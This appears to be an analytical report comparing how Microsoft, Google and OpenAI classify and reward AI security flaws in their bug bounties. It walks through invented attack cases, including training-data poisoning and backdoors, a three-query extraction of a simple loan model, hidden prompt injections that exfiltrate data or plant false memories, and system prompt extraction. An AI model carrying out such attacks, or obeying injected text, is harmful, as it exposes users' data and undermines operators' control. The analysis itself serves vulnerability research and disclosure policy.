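An attacker poisons a model by tampering with its training data, its training code, its architecture or the settings that control training. The attacker might want to plant a backdoor, an unintended behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on futures prices from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, and nothing in the training process reveals that the data is false.

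Microsoft rates poisoning as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or generates content shown directly to them. If only the attacker sees the content or is affected by the decisions, the rating is Low. The announcement also required researchers to show an effect on the finished model that wouldn't have existed without the poisoning, so slipping a few bad records into the training set isn't enough.

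The rating doesn't depend on what the poisoned model does. A backdoor in a public chatbot is Critical whether it makes the chatbot misspell a word or recommend malware. There is a good argument for this: someone who can plant a harmless backdoor can probably plant a harmful one too. The same argument applies to prompt injection, but Microsoft wants to see the security impact of a prompt injection before it assigns a severity.

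### Four labels for data

For attacks that infer information, severity depends on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft takes its four severity labels from its classification for online services. Microsoft (2023) published that classification in April 2023 to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common language for discussing a flaw's impact.

| Label | Microsoft's definition, in brief | Examples |
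|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | The most critical data; anyone who wrongly disclosed, changed or destroyed it would significantly harm the company, its shareholders, its partners or its customers | Customer data, payment data, software tokens, current and planned sales and marketing campaigns |
| Confidential | Sensitive data; disclosing, changing or destroying it would do the same parties moderate harm | Business account data, confidential source code, features and release schedules of media products |
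| General | Business data not meant for the public | Zip codes not associated with an individual, media available to anyone under a non-disclosure agreement, real-time location data |
| Public | Data meant for the public | Open-source code, announced financial reports, approved public videos |

These are labels for a company's data, and Microsoft defines them by harm to the business and the people connected with it. Real-time location data, for example, counts as General, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner it may be the most dangerous thing a system could reveal. Microsoft may have meant anonymous location data, but it specifies only that the zip codes aren't associated with an individual and doesn't add this condition for locations. It does allow itself exceptions case by case.

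Microsoft chooses the labels, so an outside researcher who has copied part of a model can't tell whether the company considers the weights Confidential or General. She therefore can't be sure which severity the bug bar assigns to her finding.

### What can an attacker learn from a model's answers?

The table has six rated attacks of this kind:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
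|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record, or group of records, was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | The missing details of a training record that the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | A sufficiently accurate copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
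| Input extraction | What another user typed into the model | Important | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | The model's architecture or weights, or enough to build a working copy | Critical | Important | Low |

The label applies to the attacker's target, which is the model for model stealing, the other user's input for input extraction, and the training data for the other four.

If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, an attacker could use membership inference to learn that Mr Singh's record was among them. Attribute inference would let an attacker who already knows Mr Singh's age and postcode use the model to infer his diagnosis. Training data reconstruction would let an attacker get the model to produce the whole record. Property inference would let an attacker learn what share of the patients had a particular disease, without identifying any of them.

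The ratings generally rise with how much the attacker learns about a person, which is sensible, but one finding can fit two rows. If the hospital trained the model only on patients from its HIV clinic, then learning that Mr Singh's record was in the training data reveals his diagnosis. That finding is Moderate as membership inference and Important as attribute inference. An analyst would have to choose between the two, and I think the higher rating is plainly right.

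Microsoft's AI table treats Highly Confidential and Confidential data identically in every row, so a customer's payment details and the release schedule of a media product get the same rating. In Microsoft's table for online services, the difference between the two classes usually determines whether a flaw is rated Critical or Important.

### How sure must the attacker be?

All these attacks produce estimates, so Microsoft considers a flaw only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy". It doesn't give a figure for that level.

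It would be hard to choose one. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 people, 10 of whom were in the hospital's training data. His method correctly picks out 6 of those 10, but it also wrongly picks out 99 of the other 990. Fewer than 6% of the 105 people it picked were in the training data, yet he could claim an accuracy of almost 90% because it classified 897 of the 1,000 people correctly.

Another method might name only two people and be right about both. It misses eight of the ten patients, but if it performs like this reliably, the attacker can be confident about the two he has found. A fixed figure for overall accuracy wouldn't show why this method is so much more dangerous, because someone who named nobody would be right about 99% of the list. MSRC probably has to judge each attack individually, so analysts may disagree.

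### Is a stolen model worse than a stolen record?

Two more invented reports show that, oddly, a flaw exposing Highly Confidential data can be rated less severe than one exposing Confidential data. In the first, a researcher finds that a customer-service model reveals the card number of a real customer whose messages were in its training data. Payment data is Highly Confidential, so the flaw is Important. In the second, a researcher sends queries to a loan-scoring model until she can build a copy that gives the same answers. Microsoft has labelled the model's weights Confidential, so the flaw is Critical.

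Copying a simple model can be surprisingly easy. Marshall and colleagues mention "equation solving", in which the attacker chooses queries that reveal the model's unknown values. Say the loan model uses only income and debt to calculate p, the probability that an applicant will repay, according to this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × income + b × debt + c

The researcher wants to find a, b and c. She enters zero for both income and debt, and the model returns 50%, so c is 0. With an income of 1 and no debt, it returns 73%, so a is about 1. With no income and a debt of 1, it returns 12%, so b is about −2. She has now copied the whole model with three queries. Copying a large language model would take far more queries because it has billions of weights.

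Microsoft doesn't explain in the announcement why it rates model stealing above training data reconstruction. One reason could be that a copied model helps with further attacks. Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker can develop attacks on the copy offline, where the owner can't see the attempts, and may be able to use the copy to infer things about the training data. For example, someone with a copy of the loan model could test thousands of false applications on it and submit only one that passes.

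A model is also expensive, and the data labels explicitly include harm to the business. But the customer whose card number leaked would be unlikely to agree that copying the loan model was worse. This part of the table ranks by severity if harm to Microsoft counts alongside harm to its users. I find the order reasonable for models that guard something, such as a fraud detector, but hard to defend for a model that recommends recipes. Reconstruction is also rated Important whether one record leaks or a million.

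The severity of the card number leak would also depend on how it happened. If a service exposed the number because of missing access controls, the flaw would be Critical under Microsoft's table for online services. It would also be Critical if a zero-click prompt injection sent the number to an attacker. If an attacker reconstructed the number from training data, or extracted it from another customer's conversation with the model, the flaw would only be Important.

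Microsoft distinguishes between flaws that reveal data directly and flaws that let somebody infer it. The distinction makes sense when the attacker has to guess, but little inference is needed when a model outputs a card number digit by digit. The ratings for prompt injection, by contrast, don't use the data labels at all. On a literal reading, a zero-click attack that stole only a user's postcode would be rated Critical, higher than the reconstruction of payment records.

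### System prompts and harmful content

A system prompt is the set of instructions a vendor gives a model before the user's conversation begins. Microsoft treats extracting a system prompt as out of scope, however the information in it is labeled, so MSRC won't rate a report that shows only a leaked prompt. The text above this row still bases severity on the classification of the inputs, "including the system prompt". That wording appears to be left over from 2023, when Microsoft rated these leaks by data label.

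The table doesn't give a reason for excluding system prompt extraction. Microsoft probably thinks that determined users will always get hold of system prompts, so developers shouldn't put secrets in them. A leak harms nobody if developers follow that advice. But extracting the prompt is out of scope even if a developer carelessly includes an access token, which Microsoft lists as an example of Highly Confidential data. The researcher would have to report what the token gives access to. For Windows, by contrast, Microsoft would give a flaw the higher rating if combining it with intended behaviour led to something worse.

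The table lists "Content-related issue" in place of a severity for reports that Microsoft assesses separately under its Responsible AI principles. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to submit these reports through the same MSRC portal as security flaws and select "AI derived harm" as the impact. Microsoft therefore accepts the reports, but researchers can't look up how serious the company will consider them.

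Microsoft publicly thanks some of the people who send these reports. Its *Acknowledgements* page for AI safety lists one person, David Noever of PeopleTec, in an entry dated January 2025. One name is very little evidence of how many people have sent reports or how Microsoft handled them.

In its guidance on jailbreaks, Microsoft (2024) describes harmful text as an isolated incident of limited harm if only one user sees it. The incident is more severe if other people can see the text or if the jailbreak makes the system carry out automated actions. According to the guidance, a jailbreak's severity should depend only on its consequences. Microsoft applies the same principle to prompt injection, but its AI bug bar has no severity levels for consequences that consist only of content.

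On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in July 2024, Paverd said the company was focusing on security issues for the moment and planned to think more broadly. He said it had needed the table because a bug bounty requires a clear definition of a bug and a common language for what the flaw affects and how severe it is.

### How the table has changed since 2019

The guide by Marshall and colleagues was Microsoft's first attempt to extend its bug bar to machine learning. They wrote it in November 2019 as a supplement to the general security bug bar, for use in triage. It describes nine threats and has no severity levels:

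- data poisoning
- model stealing
- model inversion, which recovers private features of the training data
- adversarial examples in the physical world, such as coloured light that stops a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign
- attacks on the machine-learning supply chain, in which the attacker tampers with models that other people download and reuse
- backdoors planted by a malicious provider
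- neural net reprogramming, in which a crafted query makes a system perform a task its creator never intended
- adversarial perturbation
- membership inference

The guide covers only deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. It doesn't include prompt injection. The closest attack it lists is neural net reprogramming, which it describes as abuse to be handled by closing accounts. An engineer could use the list to recognise an attack but not to find its severity, for which the guide now refers readers to MSRC's table.

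MSRC announced the table on 8 August 2023 in a post under the username anpaverd, presumably Andrew Paverd. In the post, Microsoft called prompt injection "command injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt isn't a vulnerability unless it substantially changes the model's behaviour, and to include commands that aren't text, such as a specially crafted image.

By June 2026 the company had gone back to the common name and changed several of the rules:

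| | August 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When an injection is a vulnerability | When it substantially changes the model's behaviour | When it has a specific security impact |
| What raises the severity of an injection | Showing the manipulated answer to other users, or using it for decisions that affect them | Theft of another user's data or privileged actions on that user's behalf, especially without a click |
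| Injection that only changes what another user reads | Could have a severity, potentially a higher one | Content-related issue, without a severity |
| Poisoning that affects only the attacker | Not in scope | Low |
| Extraction of a system prompt | Severity depends on the data label | Not in scope |

Suppose hidden text makes Maria's assistant write her a poem about cats instead of a summary. In 2023 this counted as a vulnerability, since the post gave "a completely different task" as its example of one. It also qualified for a higher severity, because the assistant shows the poem to somebody other than the attacker. Under the current table it has no severity. The change brings the table closer to ranking by harm, since the poem does little harm. Unfortunately, it also removes the severity from the false bank details and from the virus scanner that lets a malicious file through. The 2023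 rule would have covered both, the scanner because its decision affects other users.

Microsoft had adopted the security-impact test by July 2025, when it cited the AI bug bar as the source of the test. The dates of the other changes are less clear because the table has no revision history. The 2023 post doesn't mention training data reconstruction, but Microsoft didn't claim that the post listed every attack, so that row may have been in the table from the beginning.

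In September 2025 Microsoft removed model manipulation from the list of awards on its Copilot bounty page "to align with" the AI bug bar. But the bug bar still had a Critical rating for poisoning in June 2026, so it is unclear how the removal aligned the two. Perhaps Microsoft wanted to discourage outsiders from trying to poison a live product. That would be a reason to stop paying for such reports, but it wouldn't make the two documents consistent.

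There is no clear sign that the severity ratings have changed since June 2026. Microsoft revised the bounty page on 20 October 2026, but only added a reference to its requirements for complete reports. The page still relies on the AI bug bar for severity and still excludes system prompts and content-related issues from awards. In one place, it gives the bug bar a longer title, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. The bounty page is only indirect evidence, since Microsoft could reword a row in the bug bar without mentioning it in the page's revision history.

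### What counts besides harm?

None of the four factors that Sullivan wanted to exclude appears in the AI bug bar, and no rating depends on whether a fix exists. Microsoft rates a zero-click injection that steals data as Critical, even though it describes indirect prompt injection as an "inherent risk" of modern language models and could have used that as a reason to rate every injection low. It tries to block the theft even where it can't prevent the injection.

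Microsoft also says in the introduction to the table that "the ease of exploitation is also considered during severity assessment", but doesn't explain how. Suppose the image attack on Maria works in only 15% of attempts. Under the published rule, one analyst might keep it at Critical because an attacker can send as many emails as he likes, while another might lower it to Important.

Ease of exploitation matters to an attacker, unlike a release date, so considering it isn't the kind of convenience that Sullivan objected to. But exploitability was one of DREAD's five parameters, and Doug gave it a 2 and Tina a 10 for the same bug. The click rule solves this problem for one part of exploitability by turning it into a question that two analysts can answer the same way. An additional, undefined allowance for ease brings back some of the disagreement. It may also count the same thing twice, if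 an analyst lowers a one-click flaw to Important for the click and then to Moderate because the attack is difficult.

Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) makes exploitability look more important to severity than the AI bug bar does. It refers to severity levels defined by both MSRC's advisory rating and the Microsoft Exploitability Index, while the bug bar mentions only the advisory rating. The index estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, so using it to set severity would mix harm with likelihood, which Microsoft has elsewhere published separately. The difference may just be loose wording in a promotional post.

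The decisions about scope probably matter more than either of these. Microsoft decides by category that a leaked system prompt has no severity and that misleading content belongs to a different process. This often gives the same result as judging the harm would, because most leaked prompts and odd answers do no damage. In exceptions such as the token in the system prompt or the invoice paid to the wrong account, Microsoft still decides by category, before anyone has used the table to measure the harm.

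Microsoft also says that the ratings are guidelines, that it may classify unlisted flaws at its discretion, and that it may change the classifications at any time. Any vendor needs some discretion over unlisted flaws, because its table can't cover attacks that haven't been invented. These terms would be less of a concern if Microsoft published its reasons for each discretionary rating and kept old versions of the table available.

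Suppose a stranger's email plants a false note in the long-term memory of Maria's assistant, and for the next six months the assistant recommends the stranger's company whenever she needs a supplier. MSRC could call this prompt injection that merely influences the output, which would make it a content-related issue. It could also compare the attack to poisoning, which is Critical when the effect lasts and changes what another user sees, as it does here. Or it could decide that the table doesn't cover the case and choose any severity.

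## What criteria do other AI developers publish?

Few AI companies publish a severity table that a researcher could argue over. Piao and colleagues credited only four of the 264 vendors they surveyed with a severity framework for AI flaws, and that count is generous. Their examples are Microsoft's table, Google's assessment of impact and probability, and Meta's list of reasons for reducing a payout.

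Piao and colleagues took the companies for their survey from Gartner, a market-research firm that sorts AI products into categories such as foundation models and coding assistants. They looked for each company's reporting rules on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt, a standard file in which a website can say how to report a flaw. They collected 168 documents. They may have missed a few reporting channels among the 36% of vendors where they found none, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too.

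The policies of the 18% of vendors that mentioned AI flaws, 48 companies in all, contained 140 entries that accepted or refused some type of AI flaw. These are the main types:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Refused | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data, functions or accounts | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (Microsoft's "model stealing") | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
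| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Acceptance rates don't closely match the amount of harm. Copying a model, known as model extraction, mainly hurts the company that built it, yet nine of the ten entries on model extraction accept such reports. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors want to protect their intellectual property. Harmful output can hurt the people who use the product, but more than half of the entries refuse reports of it. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the survey, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them. The true gap may be smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on the press, which favors stories about harmful chatbot output.

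Vendors' reasons for refusing reports are also mixed. Besides the eight vendors that cited too little demonstrable impact, four cited low risk. GitHub, for example, accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. In total, there were 12 mentions of harm or risk and 14 of expected behaviour, poor reproducibility or the lack of a patch.

Most vendors with a reporting channel don't mention AI flaws, but that doesn't always mean they refuse reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI in its policy but still patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code through its agent. A researcher who relied on the policy wouldn't have known that the report was welcome.

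### What the bounties pay

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty of them used the same severity levels and rewards for AI flaws as for any other. The remaining 13 had separate rewards for AI flaws. Four of those paid less for AI flaws, and nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of comparable severity, often because the company classed its AI products as core assets. None paid more for an AI flaw than its maximum for an ordinary one.

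In those 13 programmes, a researcher can't infer a flaw's severity from the payment. A company might pay extra because it has just launched a chatbot and wants people to test it, or pay less because it expects flaws to be easy to find.

The rules also change often. Piao and colleagues used archived copies of the policies to count 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. More than half of the changes concerned which products and flaws a programme accepts, and additions outnumbered exclusions by about two to one. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to how it evaluates reports and how much it pays for them.

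The survey ended before Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025 and before OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety reports in March 2026. Both had previously refused many of the reports researchers wanted to send, and they dealt with the problem differently.

### Google's grid of impact and probability

Google used to handle many AI reports through its abuse programme. The March 2025 version of the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. One example is a technique for changing a business's Google Maps rating by posting many fake reviews that Google's systems don't catch. Reporting one business with suspicious reviews wouldn't qualify, because the programme covers weaknesses in the product.

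The panel that set the rewards judged impact and probability separately, then looked up the payment:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Impact covered harm to users, such as privacy violations and financial loss, and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to the victim's phone, and on whether the victim was likely to notice.

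The grid is symmetrical, so a very harmful attack that hardly anyone could carry out earned the same $1,337 as a minor one that anyone could. The grid therefore measures risk, in Lipner's sense, more than severity. Microsoft's AI table also accounts for probability, but mostly through one yes-or-no question about clicks. Google's panel had to weigh several factors at once, which leaves room for disagreements like Doug and Tina's over exploitability.

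Before a report reached the grid, it had to pass a scope test. Google (2023) published the first version of its AI criteria in October of that year, and by March 2025 they covered many of the same attacks as Microsoft's table. Three of the invented cases from the discussion of Microsoft would have had different results:

- An assistant reveals a system prompt that contains an access token. Microsoft excludes the extraction of system prompts, but Google accepted it if the prompt contained sensitive information.
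- An altered file gets past a virus scanner. On a literal reading of Microsoft's table this is a content-related issue. Google accepted reports in which an attacker could reliably make a security control misclassify something.
- A researcher builds an approximate copy of a confidential loan-scoring model. Microsoft rates this as Critical. Google accepted model theft only if the researcher had extracted the exact architecture or weights.

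In the first two cases, Google's rules reflected the harm better because they considered what the prompt contained and what the misled model was used to protect. Google's treatment of the third case is harder to defend, since a fraudster may need only an approximate copy of a fraud detector.

Google also refused reports about harmful things people could already do with other tools, such as getting a chatbot to answer a dangerous question when the answer is already online. This is a reasonable way to measure the harm the product adds, but it treats information as equally dangerous no matter how long it takes to find.

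### Why Google refused jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives the abuse team's three reasons for refusing jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

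Only the first of these reasons has much to do with severity. The second is a problem with running a bounty, and the third is about whether a fix exists. Google still said that jailbreaks had "real, negative effects" and that it was working on better defences, and it planned to give selected researchers grants to study them.

The same review described how hard it can be to confirm a valid report. When Google's staff couldn't reproduce a problem, they didn't know whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour happened about once in a hundred attempts. Confirming reports was even harder because closely related models differed and later training could make a flaw disappear and then come back.

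### Google's AI programme since October 2025

Google moved AI security reports into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the program covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to the problem. A flaw in Gmail's login page would presumably fall outside the program, even though Gmail has AI features.

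Google now sets the reward by combining the type of attack with the importance of the product. Its flagship products include Search, the Gemini apps, and Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive. There are two lower tiers, which Google calls "standard" and "other". Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and less central Workspace applications among the remaining products. Together with the figures from SecurityWeek, its account gives these maximum rewards before bonuses:

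| Attack | Product tier | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue action: the attack changes a victim's account or data | Flagship | $20,000 |
| Rogue action | Standard | $15,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | Flagship or standard | $15,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | Other | $10,000 |
| Phishing enablement or model theft | Highest-paying tier | $5,000 |

Phishing enablement means helping an attacker trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets. Bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the top payment to $30,000.

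The attack categories are closer to a bug bar than the old grid was, because a researcher can tell whether her attack changed a victim's data without guessing how a panel will judge its probability. But the product tier adds a factor that isn't purely about harm. A flaw in Gmail may endanger more people than the same flaw in a less popular product, which is a good reason to rate it as more severe, but losing an inbox to a rogue action is just as bad for the individual victim in either product.

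The table also shows that Microsoft and Google value model theft differently. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, the same as a zero-click theft of a user's data. Google pays at most $5,000 for a report of model theft, a third of its maximum for a report of sensitive data theft. Yet in its older rules, Google said it placed a high priority on protecting models because they often contain sensitive intellectual property. Google may think that outsiders are unlikely to steal a valuable model, or that a leaked inbox is worse, but the reward amounts don't show which.

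According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google still excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" (cases in which the model doesn't behave as its makers intended). The excluded prompt injections must be those that only change what the model writes, because injecting instructions is one of the main ways to cause the rogue actions that Google pays most for. Google says a reward programme isn't the right format for content problems, and its *How we're securing the AI frontier* says that it wants to direct such concerns to a different reporting channel. Google recommends reporting content problems through the feedback function inside the product.

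A practical argument for sending reports through the feedback function is that it can record the model version and the conversation, which Google's staff lacked when they tried to reproduce reports. However, researchers are not paid for reports they submit this way.

Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that a surge of invalid, AI-generated reports had since led Google to stop accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty programme. That programme is separate from the one for flaws in Google's AI products.

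### OpenAI's security programme

OpenAI runs two public bug bounties through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programmes. The older one covers security flaws. Under its rules, OpenAI gives most reports an initial priority from Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a list that matches types of flaw with priorities. The lowest priority, P5, is for informational findings, and OpenAI pays nothing for these.

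The taxonomy works a little like a shared bug bar, because any organisation that uses the platform can start from the same list. Piao and colleagues note that Bugcrowd and its competitor HackerOne have both added the ten risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. A researcher can therefore choose an AI category when submitting a report, even if the vendor's own policy doesn't mention AI, but the vendor still decides whether to accept the report. A shared list also can't account for what a particular assistant has access to. The same injection is much worse in an assistant that can open payroll files than in one that recommends films.

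OpenAI gives each report a standard initial priority for its type, but can adjust it at its sole discretion, based on likelihood or impact. It promises a detailed explanation if it lowers the priority.

OpenAI's programme excludes most problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI says safety problems in models aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and malicious code written at a user's request are all out of scope, though researchers can report them through a separate form without being paid. OpenAI makes an exception for problems with an additional security impact that it can verify directly.

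It also excludes running Python code in ChatGPT's sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI built for that purpose. Researchers who think they have escaped the sandbox must send the output of a command that identifies the operating system. If the output shows a particular version from 2016, they are still inside. This is a good scope test because researchers can run it before submitting and the result is unambiguous.

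In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports base payments of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses can raise a $100,000 payment to $171,925, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is high-quality. Together these bring the payment to $149,500, so the highest level of the loyalty scheme must add another 15% to reach $171,925.

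Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The payment rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which consists of a $30,000 base and the same three bonuses. A newcomer who found an equally severe flaw in an older feature and wrote an ordinary report might get only the $30,000, so the $21,577 difference is unrelated to harm.

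This isn't necessarily a fault in the scheme. Severity determines the base payment, and OpenAI applies separate multipliers for its other priorities, so a researcher can see how each one affects the payment. Google's old grid was less transparent because a low payment could mean either a small harm or an unlikely attack.

The example also shows that OpenAI can place a flaw at its highest ordinary level even if exploiting it takes a click. Microsoft's AI table would lower a prompt injection from Critical to Important if it needed one click. The two aren't directly comparable, because the account takeover may be an ordinary web flaw, but that distinction probably matters little to the victim.

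### OpenAI's safety programme

OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts several kinds of report:

- text from an outsider that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, an assistant that can act on the user's behalf, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information
- an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale
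- other potentially harmful actions by an agent, if the harm is plausible and material
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason
- ways around its controls on accounts, such as evading a ban

The programme also covers the connections between agents and other services. DIGIT reports that OpenAI wants to hear about flaws that let someone trick or bypass these connections and cause real harm, for example by acting under another person's name. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private bounty campaigns on specific harms, such as biological risks.

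This list includes many of the attacks on AI agents that people worry about most, and the requirement of material harm is close to a severity test. But OpenAI also sets two conditions that don't depend on severity. The flaw must have a practical remedy, and attacks that hijack an agent must work at least half the time.

### The discrete remedy

According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the programme's rules require that an issue be addressable through a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations. OpenAI says it wants to reward bug fixes and can't pay for requests for general improvements. In its announcement, OpenAI says reports outside the listed categories may also qualify if they identify a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

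Suppose OpenAI ran Maria's assistant. The attack that hides salaries in an image address would fit the programme better than the one that makes the assistant report a supplier's false bank details, even though the second could cost her employer far more. The obvious fix for the first is to stop the assistant from loading images from unfamiliar sites. The second has no equally simple fix, because the assistant is supposed to tell Maria what her emails say.

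The rule is reasonable for a bounty with a limited budget, because OpenAI would learn very little from a thousand reports that a model sometimes accepts false information as true. But it is a bad way to measure severity, because a flaw is no less harmful when nobody knows how to fix it. Sullivan would recognise the problem that the rule reflects OpenAI's position, which an attacker has no reason to care about.

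SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the highest payment, $7,500 at launch, is for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and include recommended steps. Outside researchers may find it difficult to recommend steps because they can see that an agent followed a stranger's instructions, but not the filters that failed to stop it.

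OpenAI sometimes rewards reports of problems that aren't discrete bugs and have no easy fix. It pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its models' biological safeguards, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. It seems willing to make this exception when it considers the potential harm serious enough.

### Why half the time?

OpenAI's reproducibility rule specifies how often an attack must work, which Microsoft and Google leave vague. Microsoft considers "ease of exploitation" without explaining how, and under Google's older AI criteria, some attacks had to work "reliably". Under OpenAI's rule, a researcher whose attack on an agent works in 15% of attempts knows that she doesn't qualify.

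If an attack usually works, OpenAI's engineers can confirm the report quickly and tell whether their fix has stopped it. An attack that works only 15% of the time might fail five times in a row even if they had changed nothing.

But a 50% minimum success rate is a strange choice if the aim is to prevent harm. An attacker who emails 1,000 people with an attack that works 15% of the time can expect about 150 victims. OpenAI wouldn't accept a report of that attack, but it could accept a report of one that works 60% of the time and can be used on only ten people.

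The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Say the attacker sends Maria five emails, and each has an independent 15% chance of hijacking her assistant. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

A researcher could call this one attack made up of five emails and claim that it meets the requirement. OpenAI could reply that the behaviour occurs in only 15% of cases. The attacker gets the salaries either way, but the wording of the rule doesn't settle who is right.

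An attack's success rate is also hard to measure accurately. Suppose an analyst tries each attack ten times and accepts those that work at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors, but the analyst would still sometimes misjudge attacks with true rates close to 50%. It might be better for a developer to ask for the measured rate and the number of attempts, then consider how many times an attacker could easily repeat the attack.

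### One attack under different rules

Take the image attack on Maria again, and suppose that it works in 60% of attempts. She doesn't need to click anything, and the attacker gets the salary spreadsheet. If each company ran the assistant as one of its main products, their rules would probably give these results:

| Rules | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI table | Critical |
| Google's older abuse rules | High impact with medium or high probability, so between $3,133.70 and $13,337 |
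| Google's AI programme | Theft of sensitive data, so up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI's safety programme | Accepted, with a reward of up to $7,500 at the rates of March 2026 |
| OpenAI's security programme | Up to $30,000 before bonuses, if OpenAI accepts it there and calls it critical |

Google's older rules don't clearly cover the image attack, because their entry on hidden prompt injections mentions attacks that change a victim's account or assets, and this one only copies data. A general clause for other valid flaws would probably cover it. The newer programme clearly does, because it lists data theft separately.

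The biggest difference is between OpenAI's two programmes, where the maximum base payment for the same leak could be $7,500 or $30,000, depending on which programme handles the report. The safety programme expressly covers text from an outsider that makes an agent leak sensitive information. The security programme makes an exception for model problems with a verifiable security impact, and the loss of a spreadsheet seems to qualify. The same teams triage reports to both programmes and may move a report from one to the other.

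If the attack worked in only 15% of attempts, its success rate would be below the minimum for OpenAI's safety programme. Microsoft might lower the rating or leave it at Critical. Under Google's older grid, the panel could have chosen a lower probability, which would have reduced the reward without excluding the report.

### Who promises a fix?

A bug bar has a fix threshold as well as severity levels. The other companies' documents are mostly about what they accept and how much they pay:

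| Criteria | What sets the level | What else counts | Fix threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI table | Type of attack, with user interaction or the sensitivity of the data for some attacks | Ease of exploitation; Microsoft's discretion | None in the table; for online services, Microsoft always prioritises Important and Critical flaws |
| Google's older abuse rules | Impact and probability | Unusual user interaction; whether other tools can already do the same | None, and no promise of a fix |
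| Google's AI programme | Type of attack and product tier | Quality and novelty of the report | None; Google has a general pledge to fix reported vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's security programme | Bugcrowd's taxonomy, adjusted for likelihood or impact | For payment: report quality, loyalty and whether the feature is new | None; OpenAI promises to fix validated vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's safety programme | Severity, with rewards at OpenAI's discretion | A practical remedy; 50% reproducibility for hijacked agents | None, and no clear promise of a fix |

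OpenAI commits to fixing validated security vulnerabilities "in a timely manner". This is in one way stronger than a severity threshold, because it doesn't exclude minor flaws. But OpenAI gives no deadline, so a researcher whose report has waited six months can't point to a broken rule. A threshold with fixed deadlines, like those Microsoft recommends to engineering teams, would be easier to enforce.

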